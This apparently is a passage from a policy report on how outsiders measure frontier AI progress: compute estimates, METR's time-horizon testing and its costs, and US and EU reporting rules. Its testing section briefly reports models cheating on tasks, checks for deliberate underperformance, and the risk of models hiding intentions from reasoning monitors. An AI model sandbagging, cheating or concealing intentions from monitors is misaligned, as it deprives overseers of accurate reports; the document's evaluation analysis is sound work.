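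Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's estimated chip sales to estimate that Horinger held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C is about 0.76 times as fast as an H100, so the 910Cs are equivalent to about 80,000 H100s, and the 910Bs bring the total to 81,000. That is about 7% of Colossus 2's total. As a check, they calculated that Horinger would have needed 11% of all the 910C chips sold by the end of March, which is plausible for one of China's largest sites.

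The 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000. If the Colossus 2 figure is right, Horinger has between 3% and 13% of its capacity, so it is far smaller even at the top of the range. Most of the uncertainty probably comes from converting power into a number of chips, since the three power estimates roughly agree. This conversion matters a lot in China because Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing per watt as Chinese ones, according to an estimate cited by Xataka. Comparing the United States and China by electricity alone would therefore greatly overstate China's position.

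Comparing two sites is easier than counting all of them. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range from 30% to 79%. It derived the world total from chip sales, so it knows roughly how much capacity the database is missing, but not where that capacity is.

### What filings add

Companies that sell shares to the public have to publish their finances, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic filed its S-1, the document that US companies file before listing, on 26 October 2026. In the section on risks, the company disclosed that it had delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its models from theft. Amodei told the public about the delay five weeks later, presenting it as a safety measure. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is scathing about the announcement,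 accepts that something was delayed because the filing says so. It also points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original start date or would see the new one, so outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the length of the delay.

Spending is better evidence of scale. According to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These company-wide figures include the cost of running models for customers and don't separate spending by model.

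### Two ways to estimate training compute

There are two standard ways to estimate training compute, and they start from different facts. The numbers in both examples below are made up.

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, by the share of that speed they achieve in practice (called utilisation) and by the time they run. Take 100,000 chips at 10^15 operations a second, with 40% utilisation for 90 days. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds, so

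100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

The model method starts from the model itself:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. For each token of training text, a model needs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, which is where the 6 comes from. With 200 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens,

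6 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The first answer is almost nine times the second, yet both could be correct for one company. The hardware method counts everything the cluster could do in 90 days, while the model method counts only one training run. The whole cluster could finish that run in about ten days, and the company might use the other eighty for experiments, reinforcement learning, other models or customers' requests. Alternatively, the company might give the run about a ninth of the chips for all 90 days, which would look the same in satellite images.

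The gap can be much larger for a real company. Suppose that a chip as fast as an H100 rents for $2 an hour, and that Anthropic spent all of its $10 billion on renting such chips. That would buy 5 billion chip-hours, or about 7 × 10^27 FLOP at 40% utilisation. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP would account for 1.4% of that quarter's compute. The rental price is a guess, but if it were twice as high, the model's share would still be below 3%.

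The model method avoids this problem, but it requires the model's parameter count and the amount of text it was trained on, which leading developers rarely publish. Research papers used to include both. Anyone can still count the parameters of a model with downloadable weights, although its developer may not disclose how much text it was trained on. For a closed model, analysts estimate size from price and speed. A larger model costs more to run per token, so the price and a guess at the profit margin suggest its size. A larger model also generally produces text more slowly on the same chips.

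The formula also leaves out a growing share of the compute used to develop a model. When legislators drafted the EU AI Act, pretraining used 90 to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now also use large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning and for generating artificial training data, and a count of parameters and pretraining tokens includes neither.

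### The mistake about Claude

On 4 December 2026, in the post that contained Anthropic's loss curve, Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Many used far less, as the Chinese news site IT之家 noted in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Anthropic clarified on X that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong.

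Some outside guesses had been several times higher. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, speculated that Anthropic had trained Mythos with around 10^27 FLOP, based on the company's overall supply of compute. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, which quotes him, notes that the long-run trend in training compute would predict roughly the same figure. Neither method used direct evidence about the model, so their agreement does little to confirm the figure.

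Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed compute estimates on LessWrong, had estimated the compute for the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but revised his estimate in a reply to backslashN. Applying the model method to his old and new assumptions shows where the difference arose.

| | Old estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
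| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Training compute | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for any given token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, and only those count in the compute formula. Analysts usually assume that a larger model gets proportionally more text, so an error in the size estimate also affects the estimate of training text. Cutting the assumed size by about 30% therefore halves the compute estimate, and halving the assumed text per parameter halves it again, although neither change is large.

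Nesov couldn't have determined from the prices of the Opus models which estimate was right. The cost of producing a token rises with the number of active parameters and falls with utilisation. He had assumed utilisation of 0.6 to 0.7 when the models serve customers, and now guesses about 0.4. Dividing the number of active parameters by utilisation gives about 1,000 for the old estimate and 1,125 for the new one, so both imply nearly the same cost per token. Outsiders can't observe utilisation, and a modest change in his guess made the same price fit a much smaller model.

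More generally, outsiders who see a much better model and assume that methods improved at the usual rate will attribute the rest of the improvement to compute, so their estimates will be too high if methods improved faster. Kaplan says that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capability. In IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, McCandlish also attributes much of the recent gain to algorithms, and says Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, though it can't see their data. It would therefore be a mistake to scale down every estimate for OpenAI or Google by the same factor.

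Anthropic's disclosure is also imprecise, since it covers only released models, and only "most" of those. Nesov thinks it is consistent with Mythos and its close relative Fable having used more than 10^26 FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 as well, so Greenblatt's guess about Mythos may still be right. It is unclear what compute Anthropic counted. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from a larger Mythos model, whose compute may or may not be in the total. Outsiders cannot check either point. A list of models with a figure and a definition for each would have been far more useful.

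According to IT之家, Kaplan's post also gives new examples where pretraining loss does not reflect the gains from later training. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876, clearly better than o3's 0.902, but scored lower on the index, at 137 to o3's 149.

The disclosure makes the Horinger comparison less reassuring. At 40% utilisation, 81,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10^26 operations in about 36 days. Even 36,000, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, could do it in about 80 days. So a site with 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 has enough raw compute to train most of the Claude models released in 2026. Huawei would need Anthropic's methods to get the same results, and would have to commit all three buildings to one run and keep the chips working together efficiently. Still, the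 size of the largest data centre is a poor guide to who can train a frontier model. backslashN drew a similar lesson for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, and the same problem affects laws that apply only above a compute threshold.

### How public sources close

A developer loses almost nothing by withholding a model's size. OpenAI withheld both inputs to the model method for GPT-4. Prices and speeds then became the main substitute, but a developer can make them less informative by changing its profit margin or running the model on different chips. An internal model has no public price or speed. These methods therefore work worst on the models that a monitor most needs to know about.

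Renting makes it harder to tell who is using a data centre. Developers rent computing capacity from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and Epoch AI says the arrangement for a given data centre is often secret. Its researchers may measure a building's capacity accurately and still not know whose models run there, or what share each tenant has. Epoch AI does list Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by its competitor SpaceXAI. An analyst who assumed the owner was the user would attribute all of that capacity to the wrong developer. Developers can also rent capacity in other countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses compute unless something like a "Know Your Customer" rule makes suppliers identify their buyers.

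Grid records can understate the electricity demand of a data centre that has a private power supply. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus* describes a project in Inner Mongolia for two unnamed internet companies. Its owner, Envision, is also building wind farms and batteries, and wants the wind farms to supply over 60% of the power for the first two phases. But wind farms are easy to see in satellite images, and in the United States a company that burns gas on site needs an air quality permit for the turbines. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and data centre industries, includes permitting and fuel supply among the main hurdles for projects that bypass the grid. Analysts may therefore be able to use permits when there is no electricity contract to consult, but many local governments don't publish them, and practice varies even within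 the United States.

The buildings are harder to hide, though some designs give analysts less to measure. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside and can still hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space. A developer could also spread its chips over many sites of less than 100 MW, which are more likely to escape notice, but it would then have to coordinate training between them.

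Public filings don't exist for companies that have never sold shares to the public, or for much of China's industry. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) report in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published estimates of China's data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. The country's biggest data centre tenant files no annual report with US regulators, and several of the largest landlords have never listed. SemiAnalysis, which published the article, arrived at over 24 gigawatts by tracking more than 1,000 individual facilities, and it sells the detailed data. Such public evidence can be expensive to assemble, and a regulator may have to buy it or build its own team.

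Developers can therefore hide a model's size and which data centre trained it more easily than they can hide the data centre itself. A regulator that can already estimate a company's total capacity would learn most by asking how the company divides it, including how much went into each model. McCandlish said that disclosing even Anthropic's rough figure hurt the company competitively. Rivals learned from it that frontier models were possible with much less compute than they may have assumed, which they couldn't have learned by counting a data centre's cooling towers.

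## Testing models directly: the access and computing it takes

A tester who can use a model can test its abilities directly instead of guessing them from its size or its developer's spending. But the tester needs the developer's permission, even if that is only a customer account, and enough money for a lot of computing.

### What each level of access reveals

Testing a model through its public interface shows what a paying customer can get it to do. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees, not even the two that top its capabilities index. Tests like this need no special access, but they come after release, when customers can already use the model.

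A tester who gets the release version of a model before launch can warn of problems while there is still time to act on them. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 this way in 2026, according to its *Updates*. The results apply to the launched model only if the developer doesn't change it after testing, so a careful tester would repeat a few tests on launch day.

Testing a version without safeguards lets evaluators measure what a model can do, including on tasks it would otherwise refuse. Suppose a model can complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks but refuses half of the tasks at random. It scores 30%, the same as a model that attempts every task but can complete only 30% of them. The difference matters because users may find a way around the safeguards, and a thief who copied the model could remove them.

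Access to a model's reasoning helps a tester judge whether its scores reflect its abilities. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers often hide the full text from customers. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI review the model's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it exposed many cases of cheating. This method depends on the model not hiding its intentions. A developer could have trained the model, perhaps by accident, to leave bad intentions out of its reasoning, so the tester also has to ask how it was trained. METR gave OpenAI a checklist of questions, and the answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading.

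Access to internal models makes estimates more current. METR's figure of 1.9 for the acceleration at Anthropic was higher than the 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because it counted newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The difference is well within the margin of error of 1.5 to 2.8. For someone watching for danger, the bigger benefit is learning what the newest model can do while only the developer's staff are using it.

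### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. It indicates task difficulty rather than the model's running time, since a model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person would.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR first pays skilled programmers, machine learning engineers and security specialists to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. It uses estimates for some tasks because it has no reliable times for them.

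METR then connects the model to a scaffold, which is software that lets it use tools and work through a task in many steps, and adjusts the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks. The model gets six separate attempts at each task in a larger set, about 1,000 attempts in all, with a limit on tokens and time. Software and human reviewers look for cheating, and METR checks whether the model had enough tokens. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

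Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write it is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If h is 16 hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is four hours. Those figures are close to METR's for Claude Mythos Preview, which were 16 hours or more at 50% and, in a chart that Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reproduces, four hours at 80%.

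The scaffold, the software that runs the model during a test, affects the result. When METR moved to new testing software in January 2026, its estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 on the same tasks fell from 94 minutes to 78. A failed test therefore shows only that the model failed with that setup, and it might have succeeded with a better one.

### Why the estimates get worse at the top

METR needs tasks a model fails as well as tasks it completes to place the model on the curve. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed some of the hardest tasks METR had. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for the model, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. An earlier estimate was about 14.5 hours, and METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed it to 8 or 20.

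METR's suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Suppose that all of them took ten hours and that b in the formula is 1. A model with a 66-hour horizon would complete 87% of them, or about 27. A model with a 132-hour horizon would complete 93%, or about 29, so completing about two more tasks would double the estimated horizon.

Extra attempts at the same tasks don't narrow the estimate much, because a given model tends to succeed or fail consistently on a given task. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR needs more long tasks. In January 2026, it raised the number from 14 to 31, which cut the top of the range for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times (METR, 2026). But it had measured how long humans take on only five of the 31, and estimated the others.

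The new tasks also lowered the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, mainly because the estimates for GPT-4 fell and the one for GPT-5 rose. METR (2026) then corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less. Forecasters shouldn't give much weight to changes of that size, because the interval for Opus 4.6 is far wider. Its top is 13 times its bottom, which is about 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days.

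When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It published a larger update in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models on abilities relevant to AI research and warned that these were getting harder to measure. The November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where the work took judgement. When asked to design new AI evaluations, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful. Longer tasks allow the test to measure more capable models, while open-ended tasks may need human graders, who cost money and can disagree.

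Some critics reject the measure altogether. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its peers. If those people took twice as long as typical professionals, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. The objection therefore weakens claims about what a model can do today more than claims about the trend. It would weaken both if the error grew with task length, which nobody can rule out while METR is estimating most of the longest times. The horizons also apply mostly to software. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

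METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning (training an existing model further). The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. People can usually make a program slightly faster, so this kind of test has no fixed ceiling and should stay useful for longer than a list of tasks that models either pass or fail. But it only compares one model with another, and it takes a day of each participant's time.

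### What a test costs

A made-up budget shows where the money goes. Suppose a tester runs 200 tasks with 10 attempts each, every attempt uses 5 million tokens, and the developer charges $20 per million tokens:

200 × 10 × 5 × $20 = $200,000

Each attempt costs $100. If the tasks become ten times longer and use ten times as many tokens, each attempt costs $1,000 and the whole test costs $2 million. It could cost more, because an agent may reread the record of its earlier steps before each new one. Without shortcuts, the amount of rereading grows with the square of the number of steps, so tasks ten times longer could need up to 100 times as many tokens. But developers often charge less for repeated text, and agents can summarise their notes, so the increase in cost is probably much closer to 10 times than 100.

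The tester could bring the cost back to $200,000 by making one attempt per task instead of ten. Since models mostly succeed or fail consistently on a given task, this would lose less information than keeping ten attempts and cutting the list to 20 tasks.

Timing people on the tasks adds to the cost. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to quit their jobs to do it. Having two people attempt each of 50 such tasks would cost at least $800,000. The tester can reuse the times until the tasks leak or become too easy, but has to pay for tokens again with every new model.

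Tests of research ability can use even more computing per attempt. METR let six models spend up to $10,000 per run trying to speed up the training of a small language model, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The best improvement was about 1.5%. Developers' own staff have far larger budgets. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day in October 2026, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000, more than twice METR's limit for a whole run, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). An outside test on a small budget may therefore understate what a model can do for its developer.

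### Who can pay

A test costing $200,000 is too expensive for most university groups to repeat with every new model. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. That would cover 355 such tests, or 35 of the $2 million version, but METR also has to pay its researchers. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has described hiring as its central constraint, because it competes with AI companies for staff.

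METR also gets free tokens from the developers it evaluates. It calls the amount "significant" and says it uses the tokens for evaluations, research and engineering. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier developers. Barnes listed free access to models among METR's conflicting incentives.

A developer could stop providing tokens after an unwelcome report. It can also influence a result by providing too few, since a model that runs out of tokens fails the task and looks less capable than it is. METR's check for this helps only if METR can then get more tokens or say publicly that it ran short.

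So far, depending on AI companies' cooperation doesn't seem to have kept METR quiet. It disclosed Anthropic's redactions and reported new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents. But outsiders can't see which tests METR decided not to propose. Some critics doubt that METR can act as a check on Anthropic while relying on the company's cooperation, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

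Public money could solve part of the problem. For released models, a government could buy tokens for testers at list price, or make developers pay into a fund they don't control. But an internal model has no list price and only one possible supplier, so even a well-funded tester would need the developer's consent or a legal right to access.

### How developers restrict testing

Terms of use commonly forbid attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. A tester who wants to know whether a model will help with a cyberattack has to send much the same requests as an attacker would, and may lose their account as a result.

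Rate limits, which cap how many tokens a customer can use per minute, slow down large tests. The $200,000 test uses 10 billion tokens, so at a million tokens a minute it would take a week. The version with tasks ten times longer would take ten weeks, and the developer might have released another model by then.

Mother Jones notes that companies can also refuse to give groups like METR early access, although governments have begun to negotiate early access of their own. A developer that expects a bad result has the most reason to refuse. Outsiders can't easily spot refusals, because a model's results may be missing for other reasons. METR warns that its list of time horizons isn't a complete record of the most capable models, and for a time it had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. It attributes such gaps to its own limited capacity.

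Developers have good reasons for some of these restrictions, including security, since every outside account gives thieves another way in. In 2026, attackers stole a METR key that gave software access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a key to an unreleased model without safeguards would have been far more valuable. METR limits information about such models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to them by codename (METR, 2026). A small university group would struggle to protect a model as well as METR does.

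Early testing also takes up chips and engineers' time shortly before a launch, when the developer can least spare them. A version of the model without safeguards could help a dishonest tester do harm.

The security and misuse arguments are weak for released models with their safeguards on, because anyone with a credit card can already use them. A regulator could reasonably require developers to exempt registered testers from account bans and raise their rate limits, as long as the testers pay. Both arguments are much stronger for internal models and versions without safeguards, where a developer might insist on running the tests on its own servers and recording everything. That would expose the testers' private tasks, and a developer that kept them could train its next model on them. METR runs its private tasks on open models through outside providers only if those providers agree to retain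 no data.

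## Requiring developers to report

A tester who needs a developer's permission learns only what the developer agrees to show. A government can instead require developers to report, and fine those that refuse or lie. American and European lawmakers have tried this several times since 2023. They were mostly trying to prevent disasters rather than measure progress, and the resulting reports contain little that a forecaster could use.

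### The rules so far

President Biden created the first US reporting duty of this kind in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, which the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It covered developers of very large models and owners of very large computing clusters. In January 2024 the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to the developers it had identified, and that September it proposed requiring quarterly reports (Federal Register, 2024). President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*), before Commerce had finalised the rule. The duty had lasted less than 15 months, which was enough time to collect baseline data but not to measure a trend.

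Three states then passed their own laws. The California Legislature passed the first, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, followed in July. The three laws share most of their definitions, often word for word.

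The EU AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026. A code of practice sets out detailed commitments that developers can sign to show they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused.

Current federal policy is voluntary. President Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026) invites developers to give the government early access to their most capable models.

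| Rule | What triggers it | Compute figures | Internal models | AI research acceleration | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 US order and 2024 proposed rule | Over 10^26 operations, or a very large cluster | Capacity of each cluster | Yes, including plans | No | Order revoked, rule never finalised |
| EU AI Act and code | Over 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Yes, to regulators on request | Partly | Partly, as a risk to assess | In force |
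| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | No | Summaries of risk assessments | No | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | No, but the regulator may add requirements | Summaries of risk assessments | No | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | No | Summaries of risk assessments | No | Starts 1 January 2027, but safety frameworks and audits wait until 2028 |
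| June 2026 US order | Classified tests of cyber ability | No | Voluntary access | No | In force |

### What the reports contain

Under SB 53, a developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a transparency report. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on its use. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators were involved. The report does not have to include the model's training compute, even though compute determines whether the law applies to the model.

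The risk summaries are also hard to compare. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis that the bill sets no specific standards for them and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage the risks. Two companies can therefore comply while using different tests, or the same test under different settings. Illinois requires the summaries to be machine-readable, which makes them easier to collect but does not help with comparison.

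Developers don't have to publish a transparency report on a model they only use internally, because the duty begins when they make the model available to someone else. Large developers must, however, send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. This is the most useful part of the state laws for a monitor, because an official may learn that a dangerous model exists before the public does. But the law doesn't require a list of internal models or their test scores. If a developer finishes three models in a quarter, as Anthropic roughly did between July and October, it could probably cover them all in one general summary.

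The state laws' reporting requirements do not cover the acceleration of AI research. The laws define catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight in ways that would be serious crimes, or escaping control. A company whose research had become five times as fast would not have to report it unless its own risk assessment discussed it.

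Incident reports have a similar gap, because theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model and used it secretly, the developer might never have to tell the state. The EU code treats theft of weights as serious even if no one is hurt, and gives signatories five days to report it. Forecasters would also want to know about a theft, since it could suddenly put a second country at the frontier.

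The 2024 proposal would have been more useful. Companies would have reported each quarter on their training activities, the ownership and protection of model weights, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities. They would also have reported activities planned for the next six months, which none of the state laws requires. A training run can take months, so officials would often have known about a model long before it existed.

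The EU has the best compute data. A developer must document the compute used to train each general-purpose model and give the figure to the EU's AI Office on request. Signatories to the code of practice also agree to estimate, where appropriate, when they will build a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution. This is the only provision in the six rules that calls for a forecast from developers. The code also lists the ability to automate AI research among the things a risk assessment should consider. But the AI Act mainly covers models on the European market, and it is unclear how far it applies to a model that only its developer uses.

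The June 2026 order gives the government access to the model itself rather than a report about it. This access can begin up to 30 days before the model's release to "other trusted partners", who get it before the public does. Officials could therefore see the model more than 30 days before public release, which is the limit given in some accounts, including PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). A draft from May allowed 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Developers can also ask the government to assess models still under development. Officials who test several models this way will learn a lot about trends in hacking ability, but nothing about compute or what is driving the trend, and the public will learn almost nothing. The Center for American Progress wrote that the administration reportedly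 finalised the framework in August and declined to publish it.

### The trouble with 10^26

All three state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the 2024 federal proposal used the same threshold. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below it, as Kaplan disclosed in December, so the state laws do not count them as frontier models, even though some of them advanced the frontier.

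A company that has trained, or started to train, even one model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. Anthropic may well qualify because of Mythos, which Nesov thought could be above that threshold. But most of the duties apply model by model. A frontier developer can release a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations without a transparency report, and if that model causes a disaster, SB 53 only encourages the developer to report it. A company that never crosses the threshold has no duties under these laws, however capable its models are.

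Anthropic publishes system cards for its smaller models anyway, so the public has lost little information so far. The gap matters more for a developer that would prefer not to publish such information.

The gap will also widen. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. The EU's threshold of 10^25 is ten times lower than the American one, which offsets only about 15 months of such progress. It would still have helped with the Opus 4 models, because Nesov's revised estimate for them, 7.3 × 10^25 operations, is above the EU threshold and below the American one.

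Legislators could lower the threshold every year to keep up, but it would then cover more and more companies far from the frontier, because what was hard to develop two years ago becomes easy for everyone. They would have to decide whether to cover every model above a fixed level of capability or only the leading ones. Covering only the leading models is enough for monitoring the frontier, but not for preventing misuse of a dangerous ability.

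Developers could also stay below the state laws' compute thresholds through distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output. The laws count the original training run plus later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but they don't mention the compute of a larger model that generated the training data. An earlier New York State Senate version of that state's bill also covered any model distilled from a frontier model, whatever its own compute, but the final Act dropped that clause. The European Commission's guidelines partly solve the problem by counting compute used to generate artificial training data.

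Hodan Omaar, a think tank analyst, objected to computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (2024), before any of these state laws passed. Compute did have advantages at the time, since a developer knows the figure before training starts, while nobody knows a model's abilities until it exists. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that a rule covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The 10^26 threshold does well on the first point but badly on the third, because outsiders' estimates of Claude's compute were several times too high.

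### Revenue, spending or capability

Revenue is much easier to verify, since auditors check it. But the state laws use it only to narrow the group. To count as a large frontier developer, a company needs both a model above 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, so the revenue test can't cover developers that the compute test misses. It also excludes a company that has billions from investors but nothing to sell yet. Such a company might be doing the research a monitor most wants to know about, but it would not have to send the state summaries of internal risks.

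The New York State Senate's *S. 6953-A* defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million on compute for training frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amended Act uses revenue instead. The change lets companies follow one definition in several states, but a spending test is better at finding unprofitable newcomers. New York's spending test was flawed, however, because it counted only spending on frontier models, which the bill defined by the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

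A trigger based on a company's total spending on AI computing would avoid this. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, so a threshold of $400 million a year would have covered it ever since, however little compute any one model used. A company knows its budget in advance, and auditors check what it spent. Training more efficiently wouldn't exempt a company unless it also cut its budget, and the leading developers have been increasing theirs. The main drawback is that the trigger would also cover companies that spend heavily on running other developers' models. Excluding them requires separating the cost of research from the cost of serving customers in the accounts, which gives companies some room to classify spending in their favor.

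The June 2026 order selects models directly by capability, which is the underlying concern. The National Security Agency's director decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified benchmarks of advanced cyber ability. This would catch a dangerous model even if it was trained on very little compute. But officials have to test a model before they know whether it qualifies, and under a voluntary scheme they can test only what a developer brings them. Because the benchmarks are secret, a developer may not be able to tell in advance whether its model will qualify. The benchmarks also cover only one kind of danger, so they could miss a model that is mediocre at hacking but excellent at AI research.

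The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, though the developer may try to rebut this. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, based on criteria such as its benchmark results, size and number of users. Designation is slower than applying a fixed threshold and leaves more room for dispute, but it lets the regulator cover models that become highly capable with unexpectedly little compute.

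For forecasting, it would make most sense to select companies by their spending and require them to report all their significant models, released or not. A trend based only on models trained with more than 10^26 operations would leave out the models in which efficiency improved most, so it would understate algorithmic progress.

### When reports are due and who reads them

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours after they have good reason to believe that one has occurred. All three states require developers to notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. These deadlines seem reasonable for emergencies.

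If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by nearly 70% between quarterly summaries, so an assessment from the first week of a quarter may be well out of date when the state receives it. California also lets the developer set a different schedule as long as it is reasonable, while New York and Illinois require the agency to agree to a different schedule. A better rule would also require a report after certain events, such as when a developer starts a large training run or begins using a new model widely in its own research.

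California's reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, and Illinois's go to its emergency management agency and attorney general. These offices are sensible places to report an accident, but they have no obvious reason to employ people who can interpret a scaling curve. New York is setting up a dedicated office within its Department of Financial Services and will charge the large developers for its cost, so the office could hire specialists without waiting for the state budget.

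The public will see very little of what developers report, because incident reports and internal-risk summaries are exempt from public records laws in all three states. The agencies will publish annual reports with anonymised totals of incidents, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Some of those totals may be zero, because the laws cover so few developers and define incidents so narrowly.

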